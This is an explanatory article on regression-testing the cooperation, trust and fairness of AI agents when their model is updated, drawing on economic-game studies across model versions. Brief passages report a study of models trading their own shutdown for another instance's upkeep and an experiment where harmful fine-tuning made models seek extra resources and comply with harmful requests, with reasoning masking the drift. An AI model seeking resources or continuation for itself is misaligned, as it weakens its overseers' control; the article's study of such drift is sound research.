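# Regression testing the social behaviour of AI agents when their model is updated

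## What changes when a working agent gets a new model

Regression testing means rerunning old tests on software after a change to find out whether something that used to work has stopped working. Software engineers do it routinely with payroll systems, compilers and web shops. AI agents need it too, but their tests also have to cover social behaviour that those systems don't have, namely how readily the agents cooperate with, trust and share with the people and programs they deal with.

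An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to reply to text with text) together with the instructions, tools and control program that let it act on someone's behalf. Most operators, the organisations that run agents, do not train their own model. They pay a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and their software sends requests to the provider's machines through an interface called an API. The provider decides how long each model stays available.

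A manufacturer might use an AI purchasing agent to buy castings, seals and packaging regularly from the same twenty suppliers. The agent negotiates prices and delivery dates, shares forecasts of the deliveries the factory will need next quarter so that suppliers can plan, and settles small disputes over late or incomplete deliveries. If the model behind it changes over a weekend, the agent will have the same instructions and the same access to the ordering system on Monday, but it may contest a shortfall that it would have let pass on Friday. Such a change is a regression if the old behaviour was acceptable and the new behaviour is worse.

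### The parts of an agent

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes an agent as a tuple, A = (π, T, μ, ω). π is the prompt, which contains the standing instructions, persona and goals; T is the set of tools; μ is the language model, including its version and the settings that control how it picks words; and ω is the control program that determines which step comes next. For the purchasing agent, π contains the buying policy, T contains the ordering system and the email account, and ω is the loop that passes each supplier's message to the model and carries out the reply. Engineers often call the code around the model a "harness".

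A model update replaces μ but leaves the operator's own code unchanged, so a reviewer who compares the code from before and after the update will find no difference.

Faults in the other parts can look like a worse model. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained that Claude's answers had deteriorated. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes, none of which altered the model available through the API. First, Anthropic lowered the default for how long the model reasons. Then a bug in the control program discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn of some sessions, which made it forgetful and repetitive. The third change was an instruction to keep the text between tool calls to 25 words or fewer. It shipped on the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7, because Anthropic adjusts the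 harness for each release. Many operators also adjust the harness when they change models, so two parts change at once. To learn what the model alone contributed, an operator has to run the old and new models with the other three parts held fixed.

### How the model changes

Sometimes the operator chooses to change the model. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October 2026 survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Of these, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a working AI system within the past year while keeping the application around it. Among those that had, 70% needed a few weeks or more of extra engineering, and only 13% found the swap close to a configuration change. In 45% of cases, the company either reworked the application after performance dropped or went back to the old model. Respondents judged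 performance in general, and the survey did not cover how their systems treated customers or suppliers. But the results show that a newer model can perform worse even on things companies already measure.

An operator can also get a new model without choosing to, if the model name in its code points to the newest version. Google offers "auto-updated aliases" for Gemini, which switch to each new stable version. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists new models under the name chat-latest on June 24, August 6 and October 7, 2026, and recommends other models for production use. An operator can instead use a pinned version, a dated identifier that the provider says will not change.

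Pinning a model version works only until the provider retires it. OpenAI has scheduled the shutdown of gpt-5-2025-08-07 and o3-2025-04-16 for December 11, 2026, after six months' notice, its minimum for generally available models. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice in *Model deprecations*. It retired eight Claude models during 2026, on six dates. On September 30, 2026, it announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, a version dated September 29, 2025, on November 30, which gave operators that had pinned it two months to test a replacement.

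Providers differ in what happens on the day a model is retired. Requests to a retired Claude model fail with an error, which is hard to miss. xAI's *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026* describes a redirect instead. Requests to eight retired models go to grok-4.3, and customers don't need to change their code. One of the eight, grok-4-0709, looks like a pinned version. An operator still using it after that date would see a normal reply from a different model. Microsoft lets the customer choose whether a deployment stops working at retirement, moves to each new default version, or moves only when the current version expires. A setting chosen months earlier can therefore determine whether a retirement causes an outage or a change in behaviour.

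The served model can also change while its name stays the same. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving systems degraded Claude's answers. One, a routing error, affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 in the worst hour of August 31 (InfoQ, 2025). Another, caused by a compiler flaw, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. The symptoms differed between platforms, and user reports did not point to a single cause. Repairs also change behaviour. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI fixed how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna process images without renaming either model, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

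That fix came with a notice, but without one, operators have to guess whether the model has changed. In *Did gemini-3.1-pro-preview change in July 2026?* (2026), a post on Google's developer forum, a team reports that it had sent the same kind of audio clips with the same settings since April and found the scores growing less consistent. The team asked whether Google had swapped the model under the same name. This is only a suspicion, and checking it from outside Google requires separate methods.

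### Why ordinary regression tests fall short

Suppose a program adds 20% tax to a price. An engineer writes down that an input of 100 should give 120, stores this with a few hundred similar cases, and reruns them all whenever anyone edits the program. If the result is 119, the latest edit broke something. This method assumes that the same input always gives the same output and that someone can say beforehand which output is correct.

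An agent can respond differently to the same input because a language model draws each next piece of text from a probability distribution. It may grant a supplier a concession on one run and refuse it on the next, even when the supplier's email is identical. Operators used to reduce this variation with a setting called temperature, where zero means the least randomness, but that option is disappearing. Anthropic removed the setting from the version of its API dated October 21, 2026, and OpenAI does not accept custom values for GPT-6 Astra. A single run is therefore weak evidence, so the test has to compare rates over many runs. Bhardwaj defines a regression as p_new < p_base − δ, where p_base is the share of runs in which the old agent behaved acceptably, p_new is the same share for the updated agent, and δ is the largest drop the operator will tolerate. If there are too few runs to decide,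 the verdict is "inconclusive".

The second assumption fails too, and more runs don't fix the problem. A supplier asks for five extra days and offers a 1% discount. The purchasing agent could accept, refuse, or ask for 2%, and a sensible human buyer might do any of these. Bhardwaj observes that agents often have no single correct output, only a distribution of acceptable behaviours. Testers call the rule that decides whether an output is acceptable a "test oracle", and writing one for social behaviour is a problem in itself. In *(why) is my prompt getting worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024) had already argued from a case study on detecting toxic text that language models need a different kind of regression testing. They cited different notions of correctness, variable output, and models' sensitivity to small prompt changes.

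Many existing test suites would not detect a model update, because engineers commonly replace the model with canned replies to keep tests fast and free. Such tests can find errors in the code around the model, but they don't check the real model's decisions. A July 2026 guide from Red Hat, a software company, describes an agent that passes every test but, in production, runs a web search each time a user types "Hello". Red Hat recommends sending fixed queries to the live agent several times and checking which tools it uses. This works well for "Hello", which clearly needs no search, but less well for the supplier who wants five more days.

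### What counts as a social disposition

A social disposition is a stable tendency in how an agent treats others, given how they behave. One odd reply in fifty is not a disposition, because it isn't stable. And because the definition accounts for how others behave, an agent that turns hostile after its suppliers do may have the same disposition as before.

Disposition differs from capability, which is what the agent can do. An updated purchasing agent might compute delivery costs more accurately but become less willing to share a forecast. The two are easy to confuse in a test. For example, an agent that misreads a supplier's apology as a threat will look unforgiving when it has actually misunderstood the message.

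A new model may write warmer emails but concede less in them, so a reviewer who skims the correspondence will get the wrong impression of how much the agent concedes. The prices agreed and the claims settled are better evidence.

A new model may also follow instructions more strictly than the old one. If the buying policy tells the agent to accept any shortfall under 1%, a stricter model will forgive more often, but this is evidence of how it follows instructions rather than of a disposition to forgive. The agent's disposition shows in cases the instructions leave open, and there are nearly always some because nobody writes a policy for every late delivery.

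Fairness can mean an equal division of gains or even treatment of counterparties, and the two need to be kept separate. Suppose a supplier can make a part for 90 and the factory would pay up to 110, so a deal creates a gain of 20. At a price of 100 the two sides share the gain equally, and at 92 the factory keeps 18. Even treatment means that two suppliers who make the same offer and have the same record get the same terms. An agent that pays every supplier 92 treats them evenly but divides the gains very unequally. An agent that pays 100 to one supplier and 92 to an identical one treats them unevenly, though it splits the gain equally with the first. An update can change either kind of fairness without the other, and an average price would not show which had changed.

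### The games that researchers use

Economists study these tendencies with small games that have fixed rules and payoffs, and researchers have used the same games to measure shifts between successive versions of language models. In the prisoner's dilemma two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. A common set of payoffs looks like this, with the agent's points first:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
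|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives the agent a higher score whatever the partner does. It scores 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. The same is true for the partner, but if both defect, each gets 1 when they could have had 3. A single round measures the agent's willingness to cooperate when defecting would score higher. Many rounds with the same partner, which is the purchasing agent's situation, also measure how the agent responds to good and bad treatment.

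Three simple strategies, always defect, tit-for-tat and grim trigger, serve as reference points. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round, then copies its partner's previous move. Grim trigger cooperates until its partner defects once, then defects in every later round. Over ten rounds, two tit-for-tat players earn 30 points each, and two constant defectors earn 10 each. When tit-for-tat plays always defect, it loses the first round and ties the rest, finishing with 9 points to its opponent's 14.

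Two rates summarise play of this kind. The reciprocation rate is how often an agent cooperates right after its partner cooperated, and the forgiveness rate is how often it cooperates right after its partner defected. Tit-for-tat scores 100% on reciprocation and 0% on forgiveness. Grim trigger also scores 0% on forgiveness, and it plays identically to tit-for-tat until a partner defects and then returns to cooperation. At that point tit-for-tat starts cooperating again, while grim trigger keeps defecting, so a test in which the partner always cooperates won't distinguish the two strategies.

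The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Four players start with 20 points each and choose how many to put into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies by 1.6 and shares out equally. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends with 32. If one player contributes nothing and the others contribute everything, that player ends with 44 and the others with 24. Researchers read contributions as willingness to support a shared benefit when free-riding would earn more points.

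In the trust game, a sender holds 10 points and passes any number of them to a receiver. The experimenter triples the points sent, and the receiver returns as many as it likes, or none. The amount sent measures trust, and the share returned measures trustworthiness. The purchasing agent takes a similar risk when it gives a supplier an honest forecast, because the supplier can use the forecast to plan production or to raise the price.

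In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split 10 points, and a responder either accepts the split or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. A responder who cared only about points would accept any positive offer, so researchers interpret rejections as a willingness to give up points to punish unfairness. Generous offers are harder to interpret because they may reflect a preference for equal shares or only a fear of rejection.

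### Why a shift in either direction can do harm

Suppose the purchasing agent cooperates less after an update and contests every small shortfall. The first month may look like a success because the claims bring in money. In the terms of the dilemma, the agent collects 5 where it used to collect 3. Suppliers who play something like tit-for-tat then stop warning the factory early about shortages and add a margin to their quotes, and both sides' payoffs fall towards 1. The loss shows up months after the update and in a different budget line.

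More cooperation can be costly too. If the forgiveness rate rises, the agent may waive the claim every time a supplier ships 2% short, which gives the supplier no reason to stop. Against such a partner, the agent is the player who keeps getting 0. An operator that tests only for less cooperation would pass this update and might even record it as an improvement.

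## How far cooperation, trust and fairness have moved between versions

Early evidence that an AI service can change within months concerned skills more than social behaviour. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT, on the same questions. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Half of the 1,000 test numbers were prime, and the June GPT-4 scored about 50% by calling almost all of them composite. It had also stopped writing out its steps, although the prompt asked for them. The accuracy score alone did not reveal these changes in how GPT-4 answered. Researchers have since used economic games to look for changes in how successive versions treat other players.

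### Twenty-five models in the same games

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the broadest comparison, covering 25 models from seven developers and 38 games. Ten of the games count as cooperation games: four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games and three other group dilemmas. Most games lasted ten rounds. Each prompt contained the rules, the history of play and the total number of rounds. It labelled the moves with neutral letters such as J and F, so that a word like "cooperate" could not influence the choice. The models had no other instructions.

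Sixteen models, most of them small and cheap, played each other, copies of themselves and scripted opponents such as tit-for-tat, five times per pairing. Nine large models played only the scripted opponents, once per pairing.

Cooperation ranged from 1.5% of moves for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. In games that mainly test calculation or coordination, the models differed much less. OpenAI's small models became less cooperative over successive versions, from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Google's Flash models became more cooperative, from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Anthropic's four large models all cooperated on between 69.0% and 71.5% of moves. People cooperate about 37% of the time in single-round prisoner's dilemmas.

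Affonso also computed how often each model cooperated after its partner had cooperated (reciprocation) and after its partner had defected (forgiveness), and described four types of player. Strict reciprocators, such as Claude Opus 4.6 (92.8% and 4.5%), usually return cooperation and seldom forgive. Grudge-holders, such as Gemini 3 Flash (83.6% and 0.3%), forgive even less. Unconditional defectors, such as GPT-5 Nano (2.1% and 1.0%), hardly react to their partner. The only model of the fourth type, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, cooperated more often after a defection (22.2%) than after cooperation (14.3%), so a supplier could get more out of such an agent by treating it badly.

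The difference between strict reciprocators and grudge-holders in Affonso's scheme is small. Opus 4.6 forgave about 8 of 179 defections, and Gemini 3 Pro, which is classed as a grudge-holder, forgave about 5 of 181. The paper lists GPT-4.1 as a strict reciprocator, although its forgiveness rate of 1.5% is below the paper's own 3% cut-off for grudge-holders. A low forgiveness rate also doesn't show that a model holds a grudge, because it is consistent with tit-for-tat as well as grim trigger.

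The models also differed in the tenth and final round, when nobody can retaliate and a player who wants only points should defect. Opus 4.6 cooperated in 55.6% of ninth rounds and 56.9% of tenth rounds, while Gemini 3 Pro dropped from 54.1% to zero. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's models may treat cooperation as valuable in itself. A simpler explanation is that Opus 4.6 was playing tit-for-tat, which ignores when the game ends and would also fit its similar rates in the two rounds. For the purchasing agent, the final round is the last order before a contract ends, when the supplier can no longer respond to an unfair claim.

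### Comparing models of the same size

The fall from 50.3% to 1.5% is between a Mini model and a Nano model, which differ in size as well as version. The table therefore uses Affonso's figures, in percentages, to compare only models that have the same size label and faced the same kinds of opponents.

| Successive versions | Cooperation | Reciprocation | Forgiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini, GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-5 Mini | 50.3, 38.5, 6.3 | 67.2, 62.9, 10.5 | 18.3, 5.6, 2.8 |
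| GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-5 Nano | 15.1, 1.5 | 35.0, 2.1 | 5.9, 1.0 |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-5.3, GPT-5.4 | 53.7, 23.0, 48.4 | 72.2, 34.0, 64.8 | 1.5, 1.8, 4.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash, 3 Flash | 8.3, 28.5, 56.8 | 12.5, 54.0, 83.6 | 6.1, 11.1, 0.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 3.1 Pro | 56.2, 35.7 | 77.5, 62.8 | 2.8, 0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 4.6 | 69.0, 70.9 | 88.7, 91.7 | 8.8, 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 | 70.4, 71.5 | 90.4, 92.8 | 4.1, 4.5 |

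Cooperation did decline in OpenAI's small models, within both the Mini and the Nano line. In the full-size models, it dropped by more than half and then recovered most of the loss. The rise in cooperation among Google's models does not extend to the Pro line, so an operator who relied on that trend would have wrongly predicted the change from 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro.

From Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3 Flash, cooperation doubled while forgiveness almost disappeared. A purchasing agent that changed this way would be more cooperative with punctual suppliers but less forgiving of one that missed a delivery. An operator who tracked only average cooperation would have missed a change in Claude Sonnet between versions 4.5 and 4.6. The average hardly moved, but cooperation in the final round rose from 32.2% (28 of 87 games) to 58.9% (53 of 90).

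Affonso wrongly warns that a business upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that "defects 33 times more frequently". Cooperation fell from 50.3% to 6.3% in that upgrade, so defection nearly doubled, from 49.7% to 93.7%. The number 33 comes from dividing GPT-4o Mini's cooperation rate by that of GPT-5 Nano, a different model. The actual increase is still large for anyone who relies on the agent to keep suppliers friendly. Among the paper's smaller errors, one supplementary note gives seven ten-round games per large model, which cannot produce a figure such as 56.9%.

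The figures for large models are less precise because each pairing ran only once, giving 56 to 90 cooperation games per model. The drop from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.3 is still clear, with 95% confidence intervals of 45.2–62.2% and 17.0–29.0%. The intervals for Gemini 3 Pro (47.3–65.1%) and 3.1 Pro (25.6–45.9%) are only 1.4 percentage points apart.

Comparisons between small and large models are even weaker, because the two groups faced different opponents. Affonso observes that Anthropic's small Haiku models cooperate about 30 points less than its large ones, and suggests that cooperation grows with a model's capacity. But Opus 4.6's partners had cooperated in 72% of the preceding rounds, and Haiku 4.5's in only 50%. If Haiku had kept its own reciprocation and forgiveness rates but met partners as cooperative as Opus's, it would have cooperated in about 51% of rounds after the first instead of 37%,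 closing almost half the gap. This estimate is rough, because the partners differed partly in response to the models' own play.

The average also combines games that don't measure quite the same thing. In the "harsh" prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector earns 7 and the partner 0, so two players who took turns defecting would average 3.5 each, more than the 3 they get from steady cooperation. In the El Farol bar problem, another of the ten games, players try to avoid a crowd, and neither staying home nor going out is clearly the cooperative move.

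All of these results come from one plain wording. Affonso planned variations with cover stories, stated goals and personality prompts but did not run them at scale. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) shows how much wording can matter. It placed GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and GLM 5.3 in a simulated world where each model instance earns credits to pay for its own upkeep. GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted its own shutdown in return for 10,000 extra credits for another instance when the prompt called that instance its "continuation", but almost never when the prompt called it a "fork" and otherwise described it identically. Perrault and Wilder tested one version per provider, so they did not measure change between versions. Still, their result means that a gap between two versions under one wording might shrink or reverse under another.

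### When models write the whole strategy

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) used a different measure of cooperation and found little sign of a decline. The models wrote complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma instead of choosing each move, and a program carried the strategies out. Willis and colleagues had devised this method and applied it to ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Zúñiga Bolívar repeated it with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

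Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies under each of three kinds of prompt. The first requested strategies directly, in game-theory terms. The second disguised the game as a real-world situation, such as a trade negotiation. The third had the model criticise and rewrite its first attempt. The model then converted its strategies into code, and all 75 played each other in matches of 1,000 rounds.

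Zúñiga Bolívar then ran 500 simulations per condition of a population of 12 players, each with one of the three attitudes. Each simulation repeatedly copied a player, favouring high scorers, and replaced another player with the copy, until all 12 shared an attitude. When the population started with four players of each attitude, the cooperative attitude took over most often in ten of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. In the other two it came second to the neutral attitude, by 4 runs out of 500 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by about three percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

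The table compares old and new models from the same provider. Each cell gives the percentages of runs that ended with all-aggressive, all-cooperative and all-neutral populations.

| Prompt | ChatGPT-4o | GPT-5.4 Mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 14 / 53 / 33 | 2 / 53 / 45 | 4 / 49 / 47 | 2 / 49 / 49 |
| Story | 13 / 38 / 49 | 12 / 45 / 43 | 14 / 42 / 44 | 5 / 48 / 47 |
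| Self-revision | 19 / 48 / 33 | 4 / 70 / 26 | 16 / 51 / 33 | 23 / 39 / 38 |

GPT-5.4 Mini produced fewer aggressive takeovers than ChatGPT-4o under every prompt and reached the highest cooperative share in the study, 70%. Claude barely changed under the direct request. Under self-revision, its share of aggressive takeovers rose from 16% to 23%, a difference small enough to be chance.

The results are more mixed when eight of the 12 players start out aggressive. Under the direct request, aggressive takeovers fell from 66% to 22% between the two OpenAI models and from 36% to 12% between the two Claude models. But they rose from 35% to 46% for OpenAI under the story prompt, and from 50% to 59% for Claude under self-revision. The same update can therefore look safer or riskier depending on how the request is made.

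Zúñiga Bolívar also added noise by giving each move a 10% chance of flipping. With equal numbers at the start, noise reduced Claude's cooperative outcomes by an average of 13 percentage points for the old model and 6 for the new one, but this apparent improvement was not statistically significant. Aggressive outcomes under noise, however, rose from the old model to the new one, from 15% to 24% with the direct request and from 17% to 28% with the story prompt.

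This comparison, too, mixes a change in size with a change in version, because GPT-5.4 Mini is a small model and ChatGPT-4o was a full-size one. The older figures come from a separate study that probably used only 100 runs per condition. All 500 runs for a given model and prompt reuse the same 75 strategies, so they can't show how much the results would differ with another batch of strategies.

Affonso and Zúñiga Bolívar did not test the same OpenAI models, and their methods could give different results even for the same model. Affonso had models choose one move at a time without assigning them an attitude. Zúñiga Bolívar assigned the attitude, so a model's own inclination could affect the results only through how it interpreted "aggressive" or "cooperative".

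The takeover counts also depend on how well the strategies score. Under the direct request, GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies cooperated with its cooperative ones in only 2.5% of moves. They provoked so much retaliation that they earned about 1.1 points a round in those matches, while the cooperative strategies earned 3.0 among themselves. Against all opponents, GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies averaged 1.05 points, compared with 1.81 for ChatGPT-4o's. Aggressive takeovers may therefore have become rarer because the newer model wrote more hostile strategies, which scored worse. The drop in takeovers is weak evidence of how GPT-5.4 Mini would handle a task such as answering a supplier's email.

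Affonso's set-up is closer to a purchasing agent that handles messages one by one, while Zúñiga Bolívar's is closer to an agent that drafts a supplier policy for other software to follow. Neither establishes what happens in large populations of agents. Zúñiga Bolívar notes that Willis and colleagues later found that newer models made outcomes worse in such populations.

### Smaller comparisons of successive versions

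de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, found a stable average for Claude and a rise for OpenAI. Their models played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a scripted partner. The script was either generous or extortionate, meaning that it cooperated just enough to keep the other player cooperating while exploiting it. Before the game, the models learned whether the partner had a cooperative, competitive or unknown reputation, and after each round they saw a picture of its facial expression. Claude 3.5 cooperated in 56.8% of rounds and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 56.7%. OpenAI's rate rose from 42.9% for GPT-4o to 54.4% for GPT-5.2.

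The weight each model gave to reputation changed more. De Melo and colleagues measured it with partial eta squared, the share of variation, from 0 to 1, that one factor explains once the other factors are set aside. The value for reputation rose from 0.166 to 0.385 between the Claude versions and fell from 0.660 to 0.248 between the OpenAI versions. An agent that changed like Claude might cooperate as much as before overall but rely more on a supplier's reputation.

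Part of the rise in cooperation among OpenAI's models may reflect better understanding of the game. The team also ran a "harmony game", in which cooperating earns more whatever the partner does. The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, and the newer ones always did. The comparison is also flawed because the newer models had to explain every decision, while the older ones did not in the main runs. De Melo and colleagues cite evidence that asking for explanations can change behaviour.

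Their last-round results, compared with Affonso's, show that whether a model defects at the end depends on the test. With a generous partner, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation, but Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in the last round of Affonso's games, which had no reputations.

The most abrupt change between neighbouring model versions appears in a study of the centipede game. Two players take turns choosing whether to take 75% of a pot of points, which ends the game and leaves the other player 25%, or to pass, which makes the pot bigger but lets the other player take it. In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) used a pot that started at 40 points and grew by 40 with each pass, up to six passes. If nobody had taken the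 pot by the end, the players split it equally in one variant of the game and got nothing in the other.

When the game ended in an equal split, GPT-5.1 passed at every turn. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released less than six months later, took the pot at every turn from the third onwards. Two players who always passed would get 140 points each, but if one took the pot at the third turn, that player would get 90 and the other 30. When the game ended with nothing for either player, GPT-5.1 still passed in the first half but became much more likely to take the pot in the second.

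Saponara and colleagues read the probability of each choice directly from the models' output, so the contrast does not come from chance variation between runs. A misunderstanding of the rules is also unlikely to explain it, because GPT-5.4 was not among the three models that failed a test of them. But the team switched off reasoning, the text a model writes for itself before it answers, and an agent that uses reasoning might behave differently.

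GPT-5.4 looks more selfish than GPT-5.1 in this game but much more cooperative than GPT-5.3 in Affonso's. Both findings can be right, since the games and the earlier versions differ, but they can't be combined into a single trend for OpenAI's models.

Some studies report stability between versions. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) compared pairs such as GPT-4o with o1 and Claude 3.5 with Claude 3.7, and concluded that models from the same family share a strategic style. The paper's own data include an exception in rock-paper-scissors, where a simple scripted opponent beat DeepSeek-V3 on average but lost to DeepSeek-R1.

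### Trust, fairness and the choice of supplier

Evidence on trust and fairness is much thinner than evidence on cooperation. On Affonso's trust index, which runs from 0 to 1, GPT-5 Nano scored 0.03 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.66. The averages were 0.57 for Anthropic, 0.44 for Google and 0.40 for OpenAI. Without GPT-5 Nano, OpenAI's other seven models would average about 0.45, so GPT-5 Nano scored far below the rest of its family. Trust also doesn't simply follow cooperation, since Llama 3.3 70B cooperated only 19.9% of the time but scored 0.59 on trust.

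In the ultimatum game, Anthropic's models offered 40–50% of the points, close to the human average of 40%. Affonso also used a game in which two players each demand a share of 100 points and both get nothing if the demands total more than 100. Anthropic's models demanded 32–41% in this game. OpenAI's newest models offered less in the first game and demanded more in the second, but Affonso doesn't give the size of either difference.

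An operator's instructions may affect trust more than the choice of model does. Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025), in *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, ran trust games with ChatGPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard between November 2023 and January 2024. Telling a model to play as a selfish or unselfish person changed its behaviour more than switching models did. They did not compare versions, so it is unknown whether a newer model would respond as strongly to the same instruction.

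Research on shopping agents offers some evidence on whether they treat sellers evenly. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop that shows eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the positions, varied prices and ratings, and asked models to buy one item for a typical person. When Google replaced the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, purchases shifted substantially between products, and the model went from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top row. In the official release, moving a product from the bottom row to the top multiplied its odds of selection by about 1.4, all else equal.

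Choices also differ between OpenAI versions. GPT-4.1 picked one fitness watch, the Fitbit Inspire, about 25% of the time, and Affonso cites 6% for GPT-5.1 from the same project. Newer models were generally better at simple comparisons. When two products were identical except that one was rated 0.1 higher, GPT-4o failed to choose the higher-rated one in 71.7% of trials and GPT-4.1 in about 16%. A model can therefore become more competent while its remaining preferences shift for reasons unrelated to the merits of the products.

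These shopping agents did not negotiate, and sellers could not respond to them, so the experiment did not test reciprocity. But the purchasing agent also reads lists of quotes. If its software always sorts suppliers by name, an update that reverses a position preference could move orders from suppliers at one end of the alphabet to those at the other.

The same-provider game comparisons described here stop at GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Perrault and Wilder's results for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 could serve as a baseline for the next comparison if someone reruns their tests with the same wording.

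### What might cause the shifts

Nobody has traced any of these changes to a particular decision in training. Affonso points to the training that providers use to shape a model's behaviour after it has learned from large amounts of text. Many providers use human ratings of answers, and Anthropic also uses a set of written principles. This could explain why Anthropic's large models resemble each other, but Affonso accepts that comparing finished models can't establish the cause. Saponara and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have tried to make GPT-5.4 less sycophantic (less inclined to tell users what they want to hear) and made it less generous in the process. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

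Experiments on smaller models show that training on one subject can change behaviour in another. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. The harmful advice made the models more likely to seek extra resources for themselves and to comply with harmful requests, while correct advice had a far smaller effect. Kaplan caused this drift on purpose and did not measure cooperation between players, and a provider's update changes many things at once. Still, the result makes it more plausible that a provider could alter how a model treats suppliers while trying to improve something else.

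Reasoning may also explain some of the change between versions, since many newer models reason before they answer and older ones did not. In Affonso's data, turning reasoning on made little difference to average cooperation in the two models tested both ways. It went from 39.8% to 39.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 28.5% to 26.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But reasoning can hide a change caused by training. Kaplan could not distinguish a Qwen model trained on three-quarters harmful advice from one trained only on correct advice when reasoning was on. When it was off, the model's answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. An operator who approves an update with reasoning on, and later turns it off to save money, could therefore see a shift in behaviour that the original test missed.

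## Defining the behaviour an update should preserve

An operator can call a shift in cooperation a regression only after deciding which behaviour to preserve. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, calls a set of inputs labelled with the correct outputs the most natural test oracle, but no such set exists for dispositions.

### No answer key for trust

Several replies to the same request can be acceptable, so correctness in agents is "distributional rather than point-valued", as Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury put it in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026). A list of acceptable replies is not enough to define a disposition, because it leaves out how often the agent should give each one. If a new supplier asks the purchasing agent for a three-month forecast, a sensible buyer might share it or decline. An agent that shares the forecast 90% of the time and one that shares it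 20% of the time could both give only acceptable replies.

Without an answer key, tests can use the old version's behaviour as the standard, but they may then preserve its faults. Programs that write regression tests automatically have long worked this way, which assumes that the existing code is correct. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites a study in which tests generated from faulty code inherited its faults, and the detection rate fell from 25% to about 14%. The old purchasing agent may have waived every claim against any supplier that apologised, without anyone noticing. A test based on that behaviour would report a firmer new version as broken.

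Another substitute is to let a language model judge which version replied better. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this in *FlipGuard* for models before and after training on human preferences, where there is also no answer key. In one of their comparisons, the share of replies judged worse after the same change was 55.9% with a scoring model, 39.9% with GPT-4 Turbo and 24.1% with Llama 3 70B. An operator who delegates the judgement therefore still sets a standard by choosing the grader.

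Bhardwaj combines three partial oracles: written contracts, statistical comparison with the old version, and metamorphic relations, which are properties that must hold between runs on related inputs. Even treatment is a good example of such a property, because a tester can check that two identical suppliers get the same terms without knowing what the right terms are.

### Three kinds of expectation

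The operator can make the problem smaller by sorting its expectations into fixed requirements, behaviour to keep within a margin, and changes it wants.

A fixed requirement applies to every run, whatever the old version did. For example, the purchasing agent must never misstate its stock to a supplier, such as by claiming to have six weeks of castings when it has only one week's worth, to get a better price. If the old version did this in 2% of negotiations, the same rate in the new version would still be a failure.

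Most social behaviour belongs in the second group. The operator has no ideal forgiveness rate in mind, but its suppliers have adapted to the present one. The operator therefore decides in advance on a tolerance margin, the largest change it will accept. When the operator wants a change, such as waiving fewer claims against suppliers that repeatedly deliver short, the update fails if the behaviour stays the same.

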